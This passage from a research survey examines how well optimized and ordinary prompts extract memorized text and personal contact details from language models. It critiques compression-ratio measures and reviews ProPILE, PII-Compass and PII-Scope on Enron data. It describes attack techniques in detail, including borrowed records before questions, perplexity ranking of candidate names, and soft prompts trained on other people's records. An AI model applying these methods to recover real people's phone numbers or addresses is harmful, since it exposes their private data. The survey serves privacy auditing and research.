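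Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports that models with at least 8 billion parameters can reconstruct arbitrary texts from a trained vector. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) reports that frozen models can produce many correct tokens in a single pass, without feeding each token back in before predicting the next. Two learned vectors were enough for hundreds of tokens, according to Tarasov and colleagues. The model never sees the earlier words in that setting, so it can't be using them to continue a memorized passage.

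Tarasov and colleagues also studied which layers of the model decode the vector. Hiding the vector from the earliest layers of Llama 3.1 8B sharply reduced the accuracy of the reconstruction, while hiding it from any single late layer made little difference. They also cut models down to their first few layers, then trained them briefly to repair the damage. With only one of its 32 layers left, Llama could still reproduce 97 tokens of a book from one vector, almost twice the length of a benchmark suffix, though a model that small has probably lost most of what it had memorized.

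### How many bits a prompt can hold

GPT-Neo's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so encoding one token takes at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits, and encoding a 50-token suffix takes at most 781 bits. A single soft-prompt vector contains 32,768 bits and could hold about 42 such suffixes. A soft prompt of 100 vectors contains 3.3 million bits and could hold about 4,200.

A model can use only a small part of this. Kuratov and colleagues measured the usable part as the drop in the text's total cross-entropy, meaning the number of bits needed to encode the text with the model's predictions, once the vector is in place:

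$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM}+\text{vector}}$$

Pythia 1.4B closely matches GPT-Neo 1.3B, with vectors of the same length and almost the same number of tokens. With Pythia, one vector saved an average of 793 bits on books and 1,108 bits on random words. That is only 2% to 3% of the nominal capacity, but it is enough for a typical arbitrary 50-token suffix. An attacker with 100 vectors has far more capacity than needed, even if later vectors add less than the first.

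A model could reconstruct a text perfectly whenever the text's cross-entropy was below the model's limit. A memorized passage has low cross-entropy because the model already predicts most of it, so the vector needs to supply only a few bits. An unfamiliar passage of the same length may need several hundred bits, which is still within the limit. Perfect reconstruction therefore reveals little about whether the model had memorized the passage.

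A soft prompt trained on a single passage may itself contain the passage's suffix, so without a control it can't show that the model memorized the suffix. A shared prompt tested on passages it wasn't trained on can't contain their suffixes, unless those passages are near-copies of ones it was trained on.

Hard prompts hold much less information. Twenty tokens carry at most 312 bits, too few for an arbitrary 50-token suffix, but ordinary prose is much more predictable and needs fewer bits. In Tarasov and colleagues' experiments, Pythia 1.4B needed about 1,639 bits for 430 tokens of a book, or 3.8 bits per token. At that rate, 50 tokens of prose take 190 bits, which would fit in 13 prompt tokens. So a text the model has never seen could in principle have a compression ratio of nearly 4.

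This estimate is rough because a sentence on its own is harder to predict than one deep inside a book. A prompt of the minimum length also may not exist, or GCG may be unable to find it. But a token limit would rule out carrying the text only if ordinary prose were as unpredictable as random tokens. The zero result on news sentences therefore depends partly on the search and the model, and a better search or a more easily steered model could change it.

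### Criticism of the compression ratio

In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported a case where this seems to have happened. They ran the published ACR code on Llama 2 13B with two short quotations from athletes. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" was widely known before the model was trained. The other quotation came from the basketball player Jalen Brunson during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

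| Quotation | Target | Shortest prompt found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky | 17 tokens | 14 tokens | 1.21 |
| Brunson | 23 tokens | 22 tokens | 1.05 |

Both quotations pass the threshold of 1. The Brunson prompt reuses several words from its quotation, including "worst", "think" and "possible scenario", while the Gretzky prompt reuses none. Even the four-token prompt for the line from *Hamlet* contains "TOBE", which gives the model the line's opening words.

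Cooper and colleagues used a looser test than the one Schwarzschild and colleagues used to define ACR, so the Brunson result is not quite a false positive for ACR as originally defined. They accepted a prompt if the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities was at least 0.9. For the 23-token quotation, that guarantees only about a 9% chance of sampling the whole text ($0.9^{23} \approx 0.09$). The original definition requires the prompt to produce the whole target every time under greedy decoding.

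They changed the test because a prompt could pass the original one and still fail in real generation. The published code tests a prompt by giving the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, and stops at the first prompt that passes. Such a prompt often makes the correct token only slightly more likely than the alternatives, so a tiny numerical difference during real generation can change which token the model picks. In 11 of their 16 runs with the original test, the prompt that the code marked as successful failed to generate the target. They had no way to check whether this affected the published results, and they don't claim that it did.

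To deal with copied words, they suggest charging for them:

$$\frac{|y|}{|x^*| + \lambda\,o}$$

Here $o$ is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. The Brunson ratio falls below 1 once the total penalty exceeds one token. If the penalty were one token per word and the prompt reused two words, the *Hamlet* ratio would fall from 3 to 2 and still pass. Cooper and colleagues suggest this penalty but haven't validated it. It would also miss a prompt that hints at the text through related words, or through tokens whose effect on the model is unrelated to their meaning.

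*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that a model can produce a text because it has learned a general rule, and that limiting the prompt's length doesn't exclude this. For example, a model asked for $2^{100}$ may give all 31 digits correctly by calculating them. Schwarzschild and colleagues similarly concede that "count from 1 to 1000" yields a huge ratio of output length to prompt length without memorization, but they set such prompts aside because their concern is creative works.

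The alternative that Morris and colleagues propose uses no optimized prompt, so there is nothing to carry the text. They compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge, and estimate the memorized information in a text $x$ as

$$-\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}$$

If the reference model needs 60 bits to encode a sentence and the model under test needs 20, the model under test has memorized 40 bits of it. If both models can calculate $2^{100}$, the measured memorization is zero. The reference model is the weak point of this measure. For real text, it was a larger model trained on a superset of the same data. If it has also memorized the sentence, that memorization is counted as general knowledge.

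Morris and colleagues conclude that generating a text is not necessarily proof of memorization. But *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls it uncontroversial that successful extraction is evidence of memorization. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the book study mainly used prefixes from the books, which don't contain the suffix the model had to produce. Morris and colleagues' point that prompts can coerce a model into almost any output applies most strongly to optimized prompts.

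Cooper and colleagues think that Morris and colleagues go too far. In their view, extraction is good evidence once the researcher has shown that the same procedure rarely works on similar texts from outside the training data. They turn this into a test. Run the procedure on $N$ such control texts $W_i$, and for the text in question $s$ compute

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + |\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}|}{N + 1}$$

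A small value means that hardly any control did as well as the text. If optimized prompts can themselves supply a text, they can supply the controls too, so the text has to do better to get a small value.

With ACR as the score and Brunson's remark as the only control, Gretzky's line gets $\hat{p} = 1/2$, the lowest value possible with one control. A claim at the 1% level needs at least 99 controls, all with lower ratios than the text. At up to 10 hours a search, that could take six weeks on one graphics card, even for a small model. Cooper and colleagues' two quotations show that passing the threshold isn't enough, but not how often the measure is wrong.

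Cooper and colleagues define the calibrated memorization rate as the success rate on training texts minus the rate on matched controls. Schwarzschild and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of this rate for the quotations. It is 47% − 11%, or 36%, if the paraphrases are the controls, and the full 47% if the news sentences are. Either way, Schwarzschild and colleagues' measure detects real memorization of famous lines, but it is less reliable for judging a single text with a ratio just above 1.

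### Controls that separate recall from carrying

The most nearly conclusive control is to attack two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the text. Xiong and colleagues describe a definition of memorization based on this comparison. It is called counterfactual memorization, and it measures how much a model's predictions for a text change when the text is in the training data. Retraining a large model for every text takes too much compute, so researchers train a few models that each leave out a group of texts. Fine-tuning takes even less compute.

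Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made such a comparison while studying models that developers had tried to make forget a text. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, which the original Llama models can't have seen. For each answer they placed trainable vectors after the question and doubled their number, up to 16, until the model gave the answer. These are the average numbers of vectors needed:

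| Model | Never trained on TOFU | Fine-tuned on TOFU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 3.07 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 3.11 | 3.21 |

Whether the models had seen the answers made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues also made the models produce strings of random characters. One vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400, although some attempts needed several restarts.

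The experiment shows that the number of vectors is a poor measure of memorization, but it doesn't rule out other measures based on soft prompts. A single vector can hold more text than any answer in TOFU, so even one gave both models more capacity than they needed. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough for every answer. The average of three probably reflects how often the optimizer got stuck. A finer measure, such as the number of bits the vector supplies, might separate the two models, since a model that already predicts an answer needs less information from the prompt.

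Looking at the vectors has not helped so far. Kuratov and colleagues found that vectors fitted to the same text from different starting points were often far apart, and sometimes no more alike than vectors for different texts. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell vectors fitted to the original model from vectors fitted to the fine-tuned one. The classifier fit its training examples, but its results on other versions of the model were inconclusive.

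The main controls and their results are as follows:

| Control | What would point to recall | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen texts | A prompt fitted to some texts also works on others | Ozdayi and colleagues' shared prompt added 9.3 points on unseen passages |
| Text newer than the model | The attack fails or needs a longer prompt | Soft prompts worked equally well; hard prompts compressed no news sentences but did compress Brunson's remark under a looser test |
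| Random strings | The attack fails | Soft prompts produced hundreds of tokens; hard prompts compressed none, as counting predicts |
| A model never trained on the text | The attack needs a longer prompt | No difference in the number of soft vectors |
| A model with random weights | The attack fails | Tried with learned prompts on other tasks, with mixed results |
| A prompt shorter than the target | A shorter prompt exists for training text but not for similar new text | 47% of quotations, 11% of paraphrases, no news sentences |

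The unseen-text control can also reveal that a prompt only seems general. Tarasov and colleagues trained a shared set of 256 directions on 50 texts and fitted only each text's position within it. SmolLM2 1.7B could then reproduce an average of 742 tokens of each text. When they froze the directions and fitted positions for 50 new texts, the average fell to about 9 tokens, because the directions had adapted to the texts they were trained on.

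Chen and colleagues suggest that hard prompts may suit such audits better because they are weaker, although they note that attackers usually use GCG to force only the first few words of a reply. The obvious next experiment is to run MiniPrompt on both of their models, with and without the fine-tuning, and compare the shortest prompts. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on the same invented authors, but they only tracked how well it compressed the answers while they were making it forget them. A comparison with the original Phi-1.5 would have shown how many of those answers a short prompt could produce from a model with no memory of them.

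## Asking for a named person's details with ordinary text prompts

An attacker looking for a named person's phone number or email address doesn't have the text needed to optimize a prompt for that target. The simplest alternative is to ask for the detail in ordinary words. If the prompt contains only a name and the model returns the correct email address, the model may have guessed it rather than memorized it, because many addresses consist of the owner's name and an employer's domain. A phone number can't be inferred from a name in this way.

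### Recall, association and guessing

In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) distinguish memorizing a personal detail from associating it with its owner. A model has memorized a detail if a sequence from the training data makes it produce that detail under greedy decoding. It can associate the detail with its owner if a prompt written without access to the training data, usually one containing the owner's name, has the same effect.

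Association matters more to an attacker, because someone who has only a name depends on the model to connect it to an address. An attacker who already has the text that precedes the address in a public document can read on and find it there.

Guessing requires neither ability. If a company's addresses follow the pattern first.last@company, anyone who knows the pattern can guess an employee's address. Phone numbers are harder to guess because their digits don't depend on the name.

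The first two abilities also overlap. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023) concede that association may always depend on some memorization. They found that models connect a name and a detail more reliably when the two appear often and close together in the training data.

### Enron addresses in GPT-Neo

Most of these experiments use the Enron corpus, a public collection of more than 600,000 emails from the collapsed energy company. It is part of the Pile, so GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia were all trained on it.

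Huang and colleagues excluded Enron's own email addresses because nearly all of them follow one pattern, which left 3,238 pairs of names and outside addresses. They prompted GPT-Neo with either the text that preceded the address in the corpus or a prompt built around the name, and counted the first email address in the next 100 tokens as the answer.

| Prompt | GPT-Neo 125M | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
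|---|---|---|---|
| 50 preceding tokens | 0.90% | 3.03% | 5.47% |
| 100 preceding tokens | 0.86% | 4.57% | 7.60% |
| 200 preceding tokens | 1.11% | 5.53% | 8.80% |
| Plain sentence with the name | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Short imitation of an email header | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Longer imitation of an email header | 0.22% | 0.49% | 1.24% |
| Five other people's addresses, then the name | 0.09% | 0.37% | 0.59% |

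Given the plain sentence, the largest model produced one correct address. The longer header did better than the short one, although it adds only the word "From" and the line that email programs put above a quoted message, neither of which gives further information about the person. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly continuing memorized sequences. They acknowledge that this prompt does not strictly fit their definition of association, because they took its format from the training data.

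Shao and colleagues later tested larger models on 3,294 pairs. The longer header extracted 2.06% of the addresses from GPT-J 6B and 3.31% (109 addresses) from GPT-NeoX 20B. For 40 of those 109, the prompt and the address appeared together word for word in the training data, and excluding them lowers the rate to 2.09%. The plain sentence extracted only one address from GPT-NeoX. Prompts for phone numbers succeeded about 1% of the time.

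To estimate how many answers were guesses, Huang and colleagues repeated the test with an equal number of addresses from outside the training data. The longer header's success rate on GPT-Neo 2.7B fell from 1.24% to 0.19%, or from 40 addresses to about six. Guessing therefore explains roughly one in seven of the original successes.

This is compatible with their finding that 36 of the 40 correct addresses followed a common pattern, such as an initial and a surname. The pattern covers only the part before the @ sign, and the model also had to supply the right domain, which the name doesn't reveal.

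When the prompt includes the email domain, a model can get some addresses right by guessing. GPT-Neo 1.3B got 16.55% of the addresses right, while a fixed rule that usually joined the first initial to the surname got 15.75%. With five example addresses from the same domain, the best model got 37.06%, while a rule that copied the most common format among the examples got 46.85%. The high rates in this setting are therefore not evidence that the model remembered anyone's address.

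### Filling a gap in a known document

An attacker may instead have a document with the personal details blacked out. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) define three attacks as games that differ in what the attacker knows:

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Goal | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The kind of data, but none of the documents | List as many details from the training data as possible | Share of all details found |
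| Reconstruction | A training passage with the detail removed | Fill the gap | Share of gaps filled correctly |
| Inference | The passage and a list of candidates that includes the answer | Pick the right candidate | Share of correct picks |

Extraction in this sense is untargeted, while the other two attacks target a chosen gap in the text. All three assume that the attacker can see the model's next-token probabilities.

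GPT-2 reads from left to right, so an ordinary prompt can use only the text before the gap. Lukas and colleagues found a way to use the text after it as well:

1. A public model that predicts missing words fills any other gaps in the passage.
2. The attacker samples 64 continuations of the text before the target gap and collects every name in them.
3. The attacker inserts each name into the gap and computes the perplexity of the whole passage.
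4. The name that gives the lowest perplexity is the answer.

If $s_0$ is the text before the gap, $s_1$ the text after it and $C$ the set of candidates, the choice is

$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c \in C}\ \text{perplexity}(s_0\, c\, s_1)$$

This method follows the usual approach of generating candidates and then ranking them, but the ranking uses evidence that wasn't available during generation. A wrong name may fit the start of a sentence but make the rest improbable.

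They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European Court of Human Rights cases, Enron emails and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. The gaps in the reconstruction test were people's names, not contact details, so the attack identifies the person in a known passage instead of finding the details of a known person. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, with and without differentially private training:

| Attack | Court cases | Enron emails | Health reviews |
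|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, text before the gap only | 5.81% | 1.75% | 0.65% |
| Reconstruction, text on both sides | 18.27% | 12.68% | 1.69% |
| The same, with private training | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.35% |
| Inference, 100 candidates | 70.11% | 50.50% | 28.31% |
| The same, with private training | 8.32% | 3.78% | 4.29% |

Using the text after the gap helped most on emails, which often name the recipient near the start, where little text comes before the name. The attack was limited mainly by how often the right name was among its candidates. When it was, the attack picked it about 70% of the time on Enron. Given the attack's overall success rate, the right name can have been among the candidates for only about a fifth of the gaps. The inference attack removes this limit by including the right name among the candidates, and it succeeds much more often.

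Lukas and colleagues excluded any name that GPT-2 could already fill in before fine-tuning. This removes the names of famous people and names that can be inferred from the rest of the passage. The fine-tuned model can still guess some names, because fine-tuning on court cases also teaches it which names are common in such cases. Testing the model on cases it had not seen would measure how much this helps it guess.

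Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the finished model, partly by adding noise during training. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

for every set of outcomes $O$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Lukas and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$, which is a weak guarantee on paper. It allows one record to make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely, since $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$. The measured protection was much better, with reconstruction below 1% on all three datasets.

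The privately trained court model still leaked some personal details. When the attack chose among 100 candidates, it was right 8.32% of the time, while a random choice would be right about 1% of the time. In the extraction test, the model revealed about 3% of the personal details in its training data, compared with 23% for the unprotected model. One likely reason for the remaining leakage is that the privacy guarantee covers a single record, and the same person can appear in many.

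### Putting another person's record before the question

In *PII-Compass*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) returned to the attacker who knows only a target's name, but also gave this attacker the text that preceded 128 other people's phone numbers in the Enron emails. They tested GPT-J 6B on 1,952 targets, each with a single ten-digit number in the corpus.

They wrote six prompts by hand and had GPT-4 write 128 more. They then put another person's record, up to 100 tokens long, in front of the handwritten prompts. The last column of the table shows the share of people whose correct number the model produced at least once.

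| Prompt | Queries per person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best handwritten prompt | 1 | About 0.15% |
| Best GPT-4 prompt | 1 | 0.2% |
| All 128 GPT-4 prompts | 128 | 0.92% |
| Handwritten prompt after the best record | 1 | 0.92% |
| One handwritten prompt after each of 128 records | 128 | 3.89% |
| All six handwritten prompts after each record | 768 | 5.68% |
| The same, with records cut to three lengths | 2,304 | 6.86% |
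| The text that preceded the target's own number | 1 | Up to 6% |

The last result with borrowed records corresponds to 134 people, or about one in 15. A single plain question recovered three or four people's numbers. One query with the best record recovered 18, but Nakka and colleagues identified that record by its success on the targets, so an attacker who didn't already know the targets' numbers might have picked a worse one.

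They argue that the borrowed record helps by making the prompt resemble the training data. They converted each prompt to a vector representing its content and plotted the vectors on a map. The plain questions lay far from the real preceding texts, and questions with a borrowed record lay closer. Questions with computer code added instead lay even further away than the plain ones. The map shows that the borrowed record made the prompts more similar to the real texts, but not that this similarity caused the higher success rate.

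A simpler effect may also contribute. For four of the six handwritten prompts, the best record was the same short note, which ends with a statement that someone's number follows. A phone number is the natural continuation of a prompt like that.

The rate of one in 15 is also generous because it counts a success if any of up to 2,304 replies about a person contains the right number. An attacker would still have to work out which number was right. With that many attempts, some matches could be luck. If a company's phone numbers all share their first six digits, only 10,000 endings are possible, and 2,304 different guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The true effect of luck is probably much smaller, because replies repeat and the targets' numbers don't all belong to one company. But Nakka and colleagues report no test on numbers from outside the training data, which would have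 measured it.

The gain from borrowed records is probably not all luck, because 128 queries with records found four times as many numbers as 128 queries with GPT-4's prompts. Sampling 128 replies to each handwritten prompt also did worse than using records, reaching at most 1.3%.

*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, then studied email addresses in GPT-J. They noticed that the 3,333 people in the usual Enron test set share only 404 domains, and that the 30 most common domains cover about 45% of the people. The example addresses used in an attack can therefore include the target's domain by accident. To prevent this, they kept one person per domain and removed unclear names, which left 308 targets and 64 people whose details the attacker knew.

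| Prompt | Best single query | At least once in many queries |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2.6% | 14.0% (256 queries) |
| Other people's names and addresses, then the name | 8.1% | 23.4% (440 queries) |
| Another person's record, then the name | 8.8% | 28.9% (768 queries) |
| The target's own preceding text | 15.6% | 39.0% (256 queries) |

The abstract describes the largest of these gains as fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.0%. That overstates the benefit of repeated queries, because the single-query figures in the first and last rows come from random sampling. With greedy decoding, one name-only query reached 3.9% and one query with the target's own text 21.5%. Compared with these greedy results, many queries multiply the success rate by about 3.6 and 1.8, respectively.

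*PII-Scope* also gives evidence that much of the benefit of a borrowed record comes from its format. Adding five tokens of email punctuation to the best name-only prompt raised its success rate from 3.9% to 6.8%, while adding a ten-token fragment that included someone's full address raised it only to 4.8%. The five tokens contain no personal information, so they can only have helped by indicating the kind of text the model was continuing.

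### How much is left when the prompt gives no clues

In January 2026, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argued that earlier studies had mistaken clues in the prompt for memory. They measure the clues in a prompt $p$ by comparing it with the target detail $s$:

$$c(s, p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}$$

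The comparison ignores case and punctuation. For a phone number, it uses only the digits. For an email address, it leaves out endings such as ".com", scores the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, and averages the two scores, weighted by the length of each part. A score of 0 means the prompt contains none of the detail, and 1 means it contains all of it.

They tested three multilingual models on names, addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, all taken from the models' public training data. The largest, mGPT 13B, got these results when prompted with the 100 tokens that preceded each detail:

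| Detail | Recovered | Success rate | Average overlap when recovered | Average overlap otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The success rate was close to zero in every language for prompts with an overlap below 0.5. Luo and colleagues read the successful phone prompts and found that many already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits.

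Prompts built around a name did even worse. With six prompts per person, the success rate for email addresses was 0.06%, and 143 of the 172 correct answers were Gmail addresses, mostly close copies of the owner's name. In a comparison with 16,826 sets of details that were not in the training data, mGPT 13B recovered these about as often as details that were, at each level of overlap. A correct address from this model is therefore hardly any evidence of memorization.

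The result doesn't carry over to the Enron experiments so easily, partly because of how the overlap score treats domains. Take an invented person, Mira Tolland, with the address mira.tolland@quarry.example, and the prompt "The email of Mira Tolland is". The prompt contains all 11 letters of her name but shares at most one letter in a row with the six-letter domain. The overlap is

$$\frac{11 \times 1 + 6 \times \tfrac{1}{6}}{11 + 6} \approx 0.71$$

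A limit of 0.5 would exclude this address from the count, even though nobody could guess it from her name without also knowing where she works. A correct answer with low overlap is strong evidence of memorization, but one with high overlap could have been memorized or guessed. Gmail addresses are easy to guess in full because so many people use Gmail, but addresses at a small company are not, because the domain is hard to guess.

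Huang and colleagues' comparison supports this reading. GPT-Neo 2.7B did more than six times as well on Enron addresses from its training data as on other Enron addresses, whereas mGPT showed almost no difference.

Luo and colleagues repeated part of their study with GPT-J and the Enron emails. Prompting with the preceding text recovered 333 addresses (0.95%). The average overlap was 0.77 for these successes and 0.55 for the failures. Name-only prompts succeeded 28 times, and half of those addresses were at general providers such as Hotmail. They don't report success rates by level of overlap or a comparison with unseen addresses for this test, so it separates memory from guessing less well than the multilingual test does.

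Their counts may also be low because they let the model write at most 15 new tokens, which could cut off a long address or one that comes after a few other words. Shao and colleagues allowed 100 tokens, and their four name-only prompts succeeded 101 times with the same model. The wording of the prompts may differ as well.

The cue-controlled study therefore doesn't overturn the earlier Enron rates, but it changes how some of them should be interpreted. The rates for prompts that include the domain came mostly from guessing, as the fixed rule had already shown, while the 1.24% rate for names alone mostly did not. The phone results in *PII-Compass* are the least certain, because the text before a person's phone number could contain a similar fax number, which would inflate the rate of up to 6% for the target's own preceding text, and because Luo and colleagues checked only email addresses in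 their GPT-J test.

### Checking the output against the Enron data

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) studied how many of the contact details that models write are real. They tested seven models trained on the Pile, in 63 runs of 5,000 prompts each. They then compared every email address and phone number in the output with 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur in the Pile's Enron emails.

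Their attack was untargeted, since it counted any real detail regardless of its owner. It used three kinds of prompt: blank email headers, sentences that lead up to an address or phone number, and the first twelve words of real training emails. These are the average numbers of distinct real email addresses per run, leaving out the smallest model, which produced almost none:

| Model | Blank header | Leading sentence | Start of a real email |
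|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Pythia 410M | 88 | 3 | 75 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 172 | 27 | 163 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 263 | 18 | 184 |
| GPT-J 6B | 374 | 114 | 413 |

With the leading sentences, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 of them were in the Enron data. It also wrote 939 phone numbers, 15 of which were in the data. An earlier study with the same model and prompts reported 245 addresses without checking whether they were real. Counting everything that looks like an address can exaggerate a leak many times over, although checking only against the Enron data misses real addresses from other parts of the Pile.

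This finding doesn't affect the rates for named people, because those studies compared each answer with the person's known address or number. Like those studies, it shows that the prompt's format matters. Blank headers contain no training text, yet they drew about as many real addresses from GPT-J as the openings of real emails did. They drew fewer phone numbers, 76 per run compared with 180 from real openings.

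A match with the data doesn't prove that the model memorized the detail. Makhlouf and colleagues kept Enron's own email addresses, which Huang and colleagues had excluded as too easy to guess. They acknowledge that a model could produce some of these addresses by following the company's pattern. Phone numbers can also match by chance. If a company uses 3,000 of the 10,000 numbers in its block, three in ten invented endings will belong to someone.

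The effect of repetition is better evidence that the models memorized addresses. Across all 63 runs, the models produced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occur once in the training data (0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occur at least 50 times (26.9%). In 2022, Huang and colleagues had seen the same tendency with named people. The addresses that GPT-Neo 2.7B produced correctly from the longer header occurred a median of 20.5 times in the corpus, compared with a median of 6 for the whole test set.

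For phone numbers, the rate rose from 1.4% for those that occur once to 26.3% for those that occur at least 46 times. The higher starting rate may partly reflect chance matches. That rate would also be of little use to someone looking for a particular person, because a phone number, unlike most email addresses, gives no hint of its owner.

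## Optimized prompts for a named person's details

An attacker who already knows some other people's details can train a single soft prompt on them and place it before a question about the target. The target's detail isn't used to train the soft prompt, so the prompt can't simply contain it unless one of those other people has the same detail. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *ProPILE* as a test that a company could run on its own model, along with a simpler test for the public.

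### ProPILE's two tests

The public test needs only black-box access. A person writes several differently worded prompts that contain all of their own details except one, and checks whether the model supplies the missing detail. When the prompt included a phone number as well as a name, the model produced the right email address about five times as often, but a stranger would often lack such extra details. garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, now includes probes based on this test.

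The company's test needs white-box access. Kim and colleagues placed 20 trainable vectors before a question about a person's phone number. They kept the model frozen and trained the vectors on other people's phone numbers, making the correct numbers more probable.

The researchers tested OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta whose training data includes the Pile. To build records, they searched the Pile for documents that contained a name, phone number, email address and physical address, and treated the four as belonging together. This gave 10,000 test records, plus 128 others for training. This way of building records makes some mistakes, and at least one record was for a hotel rather than a person.

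| Prompt | Correct phone numbers |
|---|---|
| Five plain wordings, as reported | 0.0047% |
| One plain wording, from the transfer test | 5 people (0.05%) |
| Soft prompt trained on 16 records | 0.12% |
| Soft prompt trained on 128 records | 1.3% (1.5% elsewhere in the paper) |

The figure of 0.0047% must be wrong, because 0.0047% of 10,000 people is less than one person. With a baseline of five people, the soft prompt increased the number of correct answers about 26-fold, to 130. The published figures imply a 277-fold increase.

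Even the smaller increase may be overstated. Kim and colleagues trained for 700 passes through the data and kept the version with the most exact matches, but they don't state which people they used to choose it. They also don't report how many different numbers the 130 included. If 1% of the test records listed the same office number, a prompt that always produced that number would score 1%. The soft prompt could store such a number, since ten digits take about 33 bits and, by the earlier capacity estimate, a single vector can supply several hundred.

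### Why a higher likelihood is not a recovery

Kim and colleagues also measured how probable the model considered each correct detail, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They summarize the results as the share of people whose detail has a probability above $1/k$:

$$\gamma_{<k} = \frac{\text{number of people with } P(\text{detail} \mid \text{prompt}) > 1/k}{\text{number of people}}$$

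For anyone above this line, the chance that at least one of $k$ random replies includes the correct detail is about 63% or more. The measure can reveal risks that a single reply would miss. If 10,000 users each made ten attempts at a detail with a probability of 0.01%, about ten attempts would succeed, though the users would not know which ones.

As a check, Kim and colleagues compared the probability of each person's real detail with that of a detail from a randomly chosen record. The real detail was more probable on average for all five kinds tested, and the difference was statistically significant for all except university affiliation.

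This comparison doesn't measure memorization alone. An email address often contains part of its owner's name, so a model should assign that address a higher probability than a stranger's, even if neither was in its training data. OPT-1.3B got the part before the @ sign right for 9.05% of people but the whole address for 0.29%. For phone numbers, it got the area code right for 17.68% of people and the first nine digits for 0.12%.

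The difference between likelihood and recovery matters most in the transfer test. Kim and colleagues adapted the soft prompt for other models by replacing each vector with the nearest real token and placing the resulting text before the question.

| Model | Average likelihood, plain question | Average likelihood, converted prompt | Correct numbers, plain | Correct numbers, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
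| OPT-350M | 1.05 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 6.06 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.47 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 1.39 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.18 × 10⁻⁶ | 14 | 15 |

On OPT-1.3B, the model for which Kim and colleagues had trained the prompt, the average likelihood rose 57-fold, but the number of correct answers fell from five to three. A likelihood of 3.47 × 10⁻⁶ still means about 288,000 attempts per success. They treat the higher likelihoods as confirmation that prompts can transfer, but converting the soft prompt to text had removed nearly all of its practical benefit.

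### How much depends on the choice of prompt

*PII-Scope* compared soft prompts with other attacks for extracting email addresses from GPT-J, using the same 308 targets. The standard soft prompt had 50 vectors, trained on the 64 people whose details the attacker knew.

The success of all the attacks depended on details that an attacker would have trouble choosing in advance. When the prompt listed other people's names and addresses as examples, two well-chosen examples recovered 7.8% of the targets' addresses, about as many as 32 examples did. With more than 32 examples, changing their order could change the recovery rate by over two percentage points.

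Soft prompts worked best with 40 to 60 vectors, and their starting values strongly affected the results. Nakka and colleagues started some prompts from sentences that described the task and others from nonsense. Nonsense did better on average with three of the four question formats. The best starting text, a sentence beginning "the while into light chasing the quick mat", led to a rate of 8.4%, and they could not explain why. In ProPILE, by contrast, starting from the word "phone" helped, but starting from random numbers or the average of all token vectors did not.

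The success rate also rose and fell unpredictably during training. Nakka and colleagues report the best of 20 passes for each soft prompt, but an attacker who didn't know the answers could not tell which pass was best. Their soft-prompt figures are therefore upper estimates.

Averages over several starts give a better idea of the typical benefit. The best plain question recovered 3.9% of the addresses, or 12 people. Adding a soft prompt before the same question raised the average to 7.3%, or about 22 people. But adding five tokens of email punctuation raised the rate to 6.8% without any training. The punctuation was the best of many fragments, and the plain question was also chosen for its result, so selection inflates both the 6.8% and the 3.9%.

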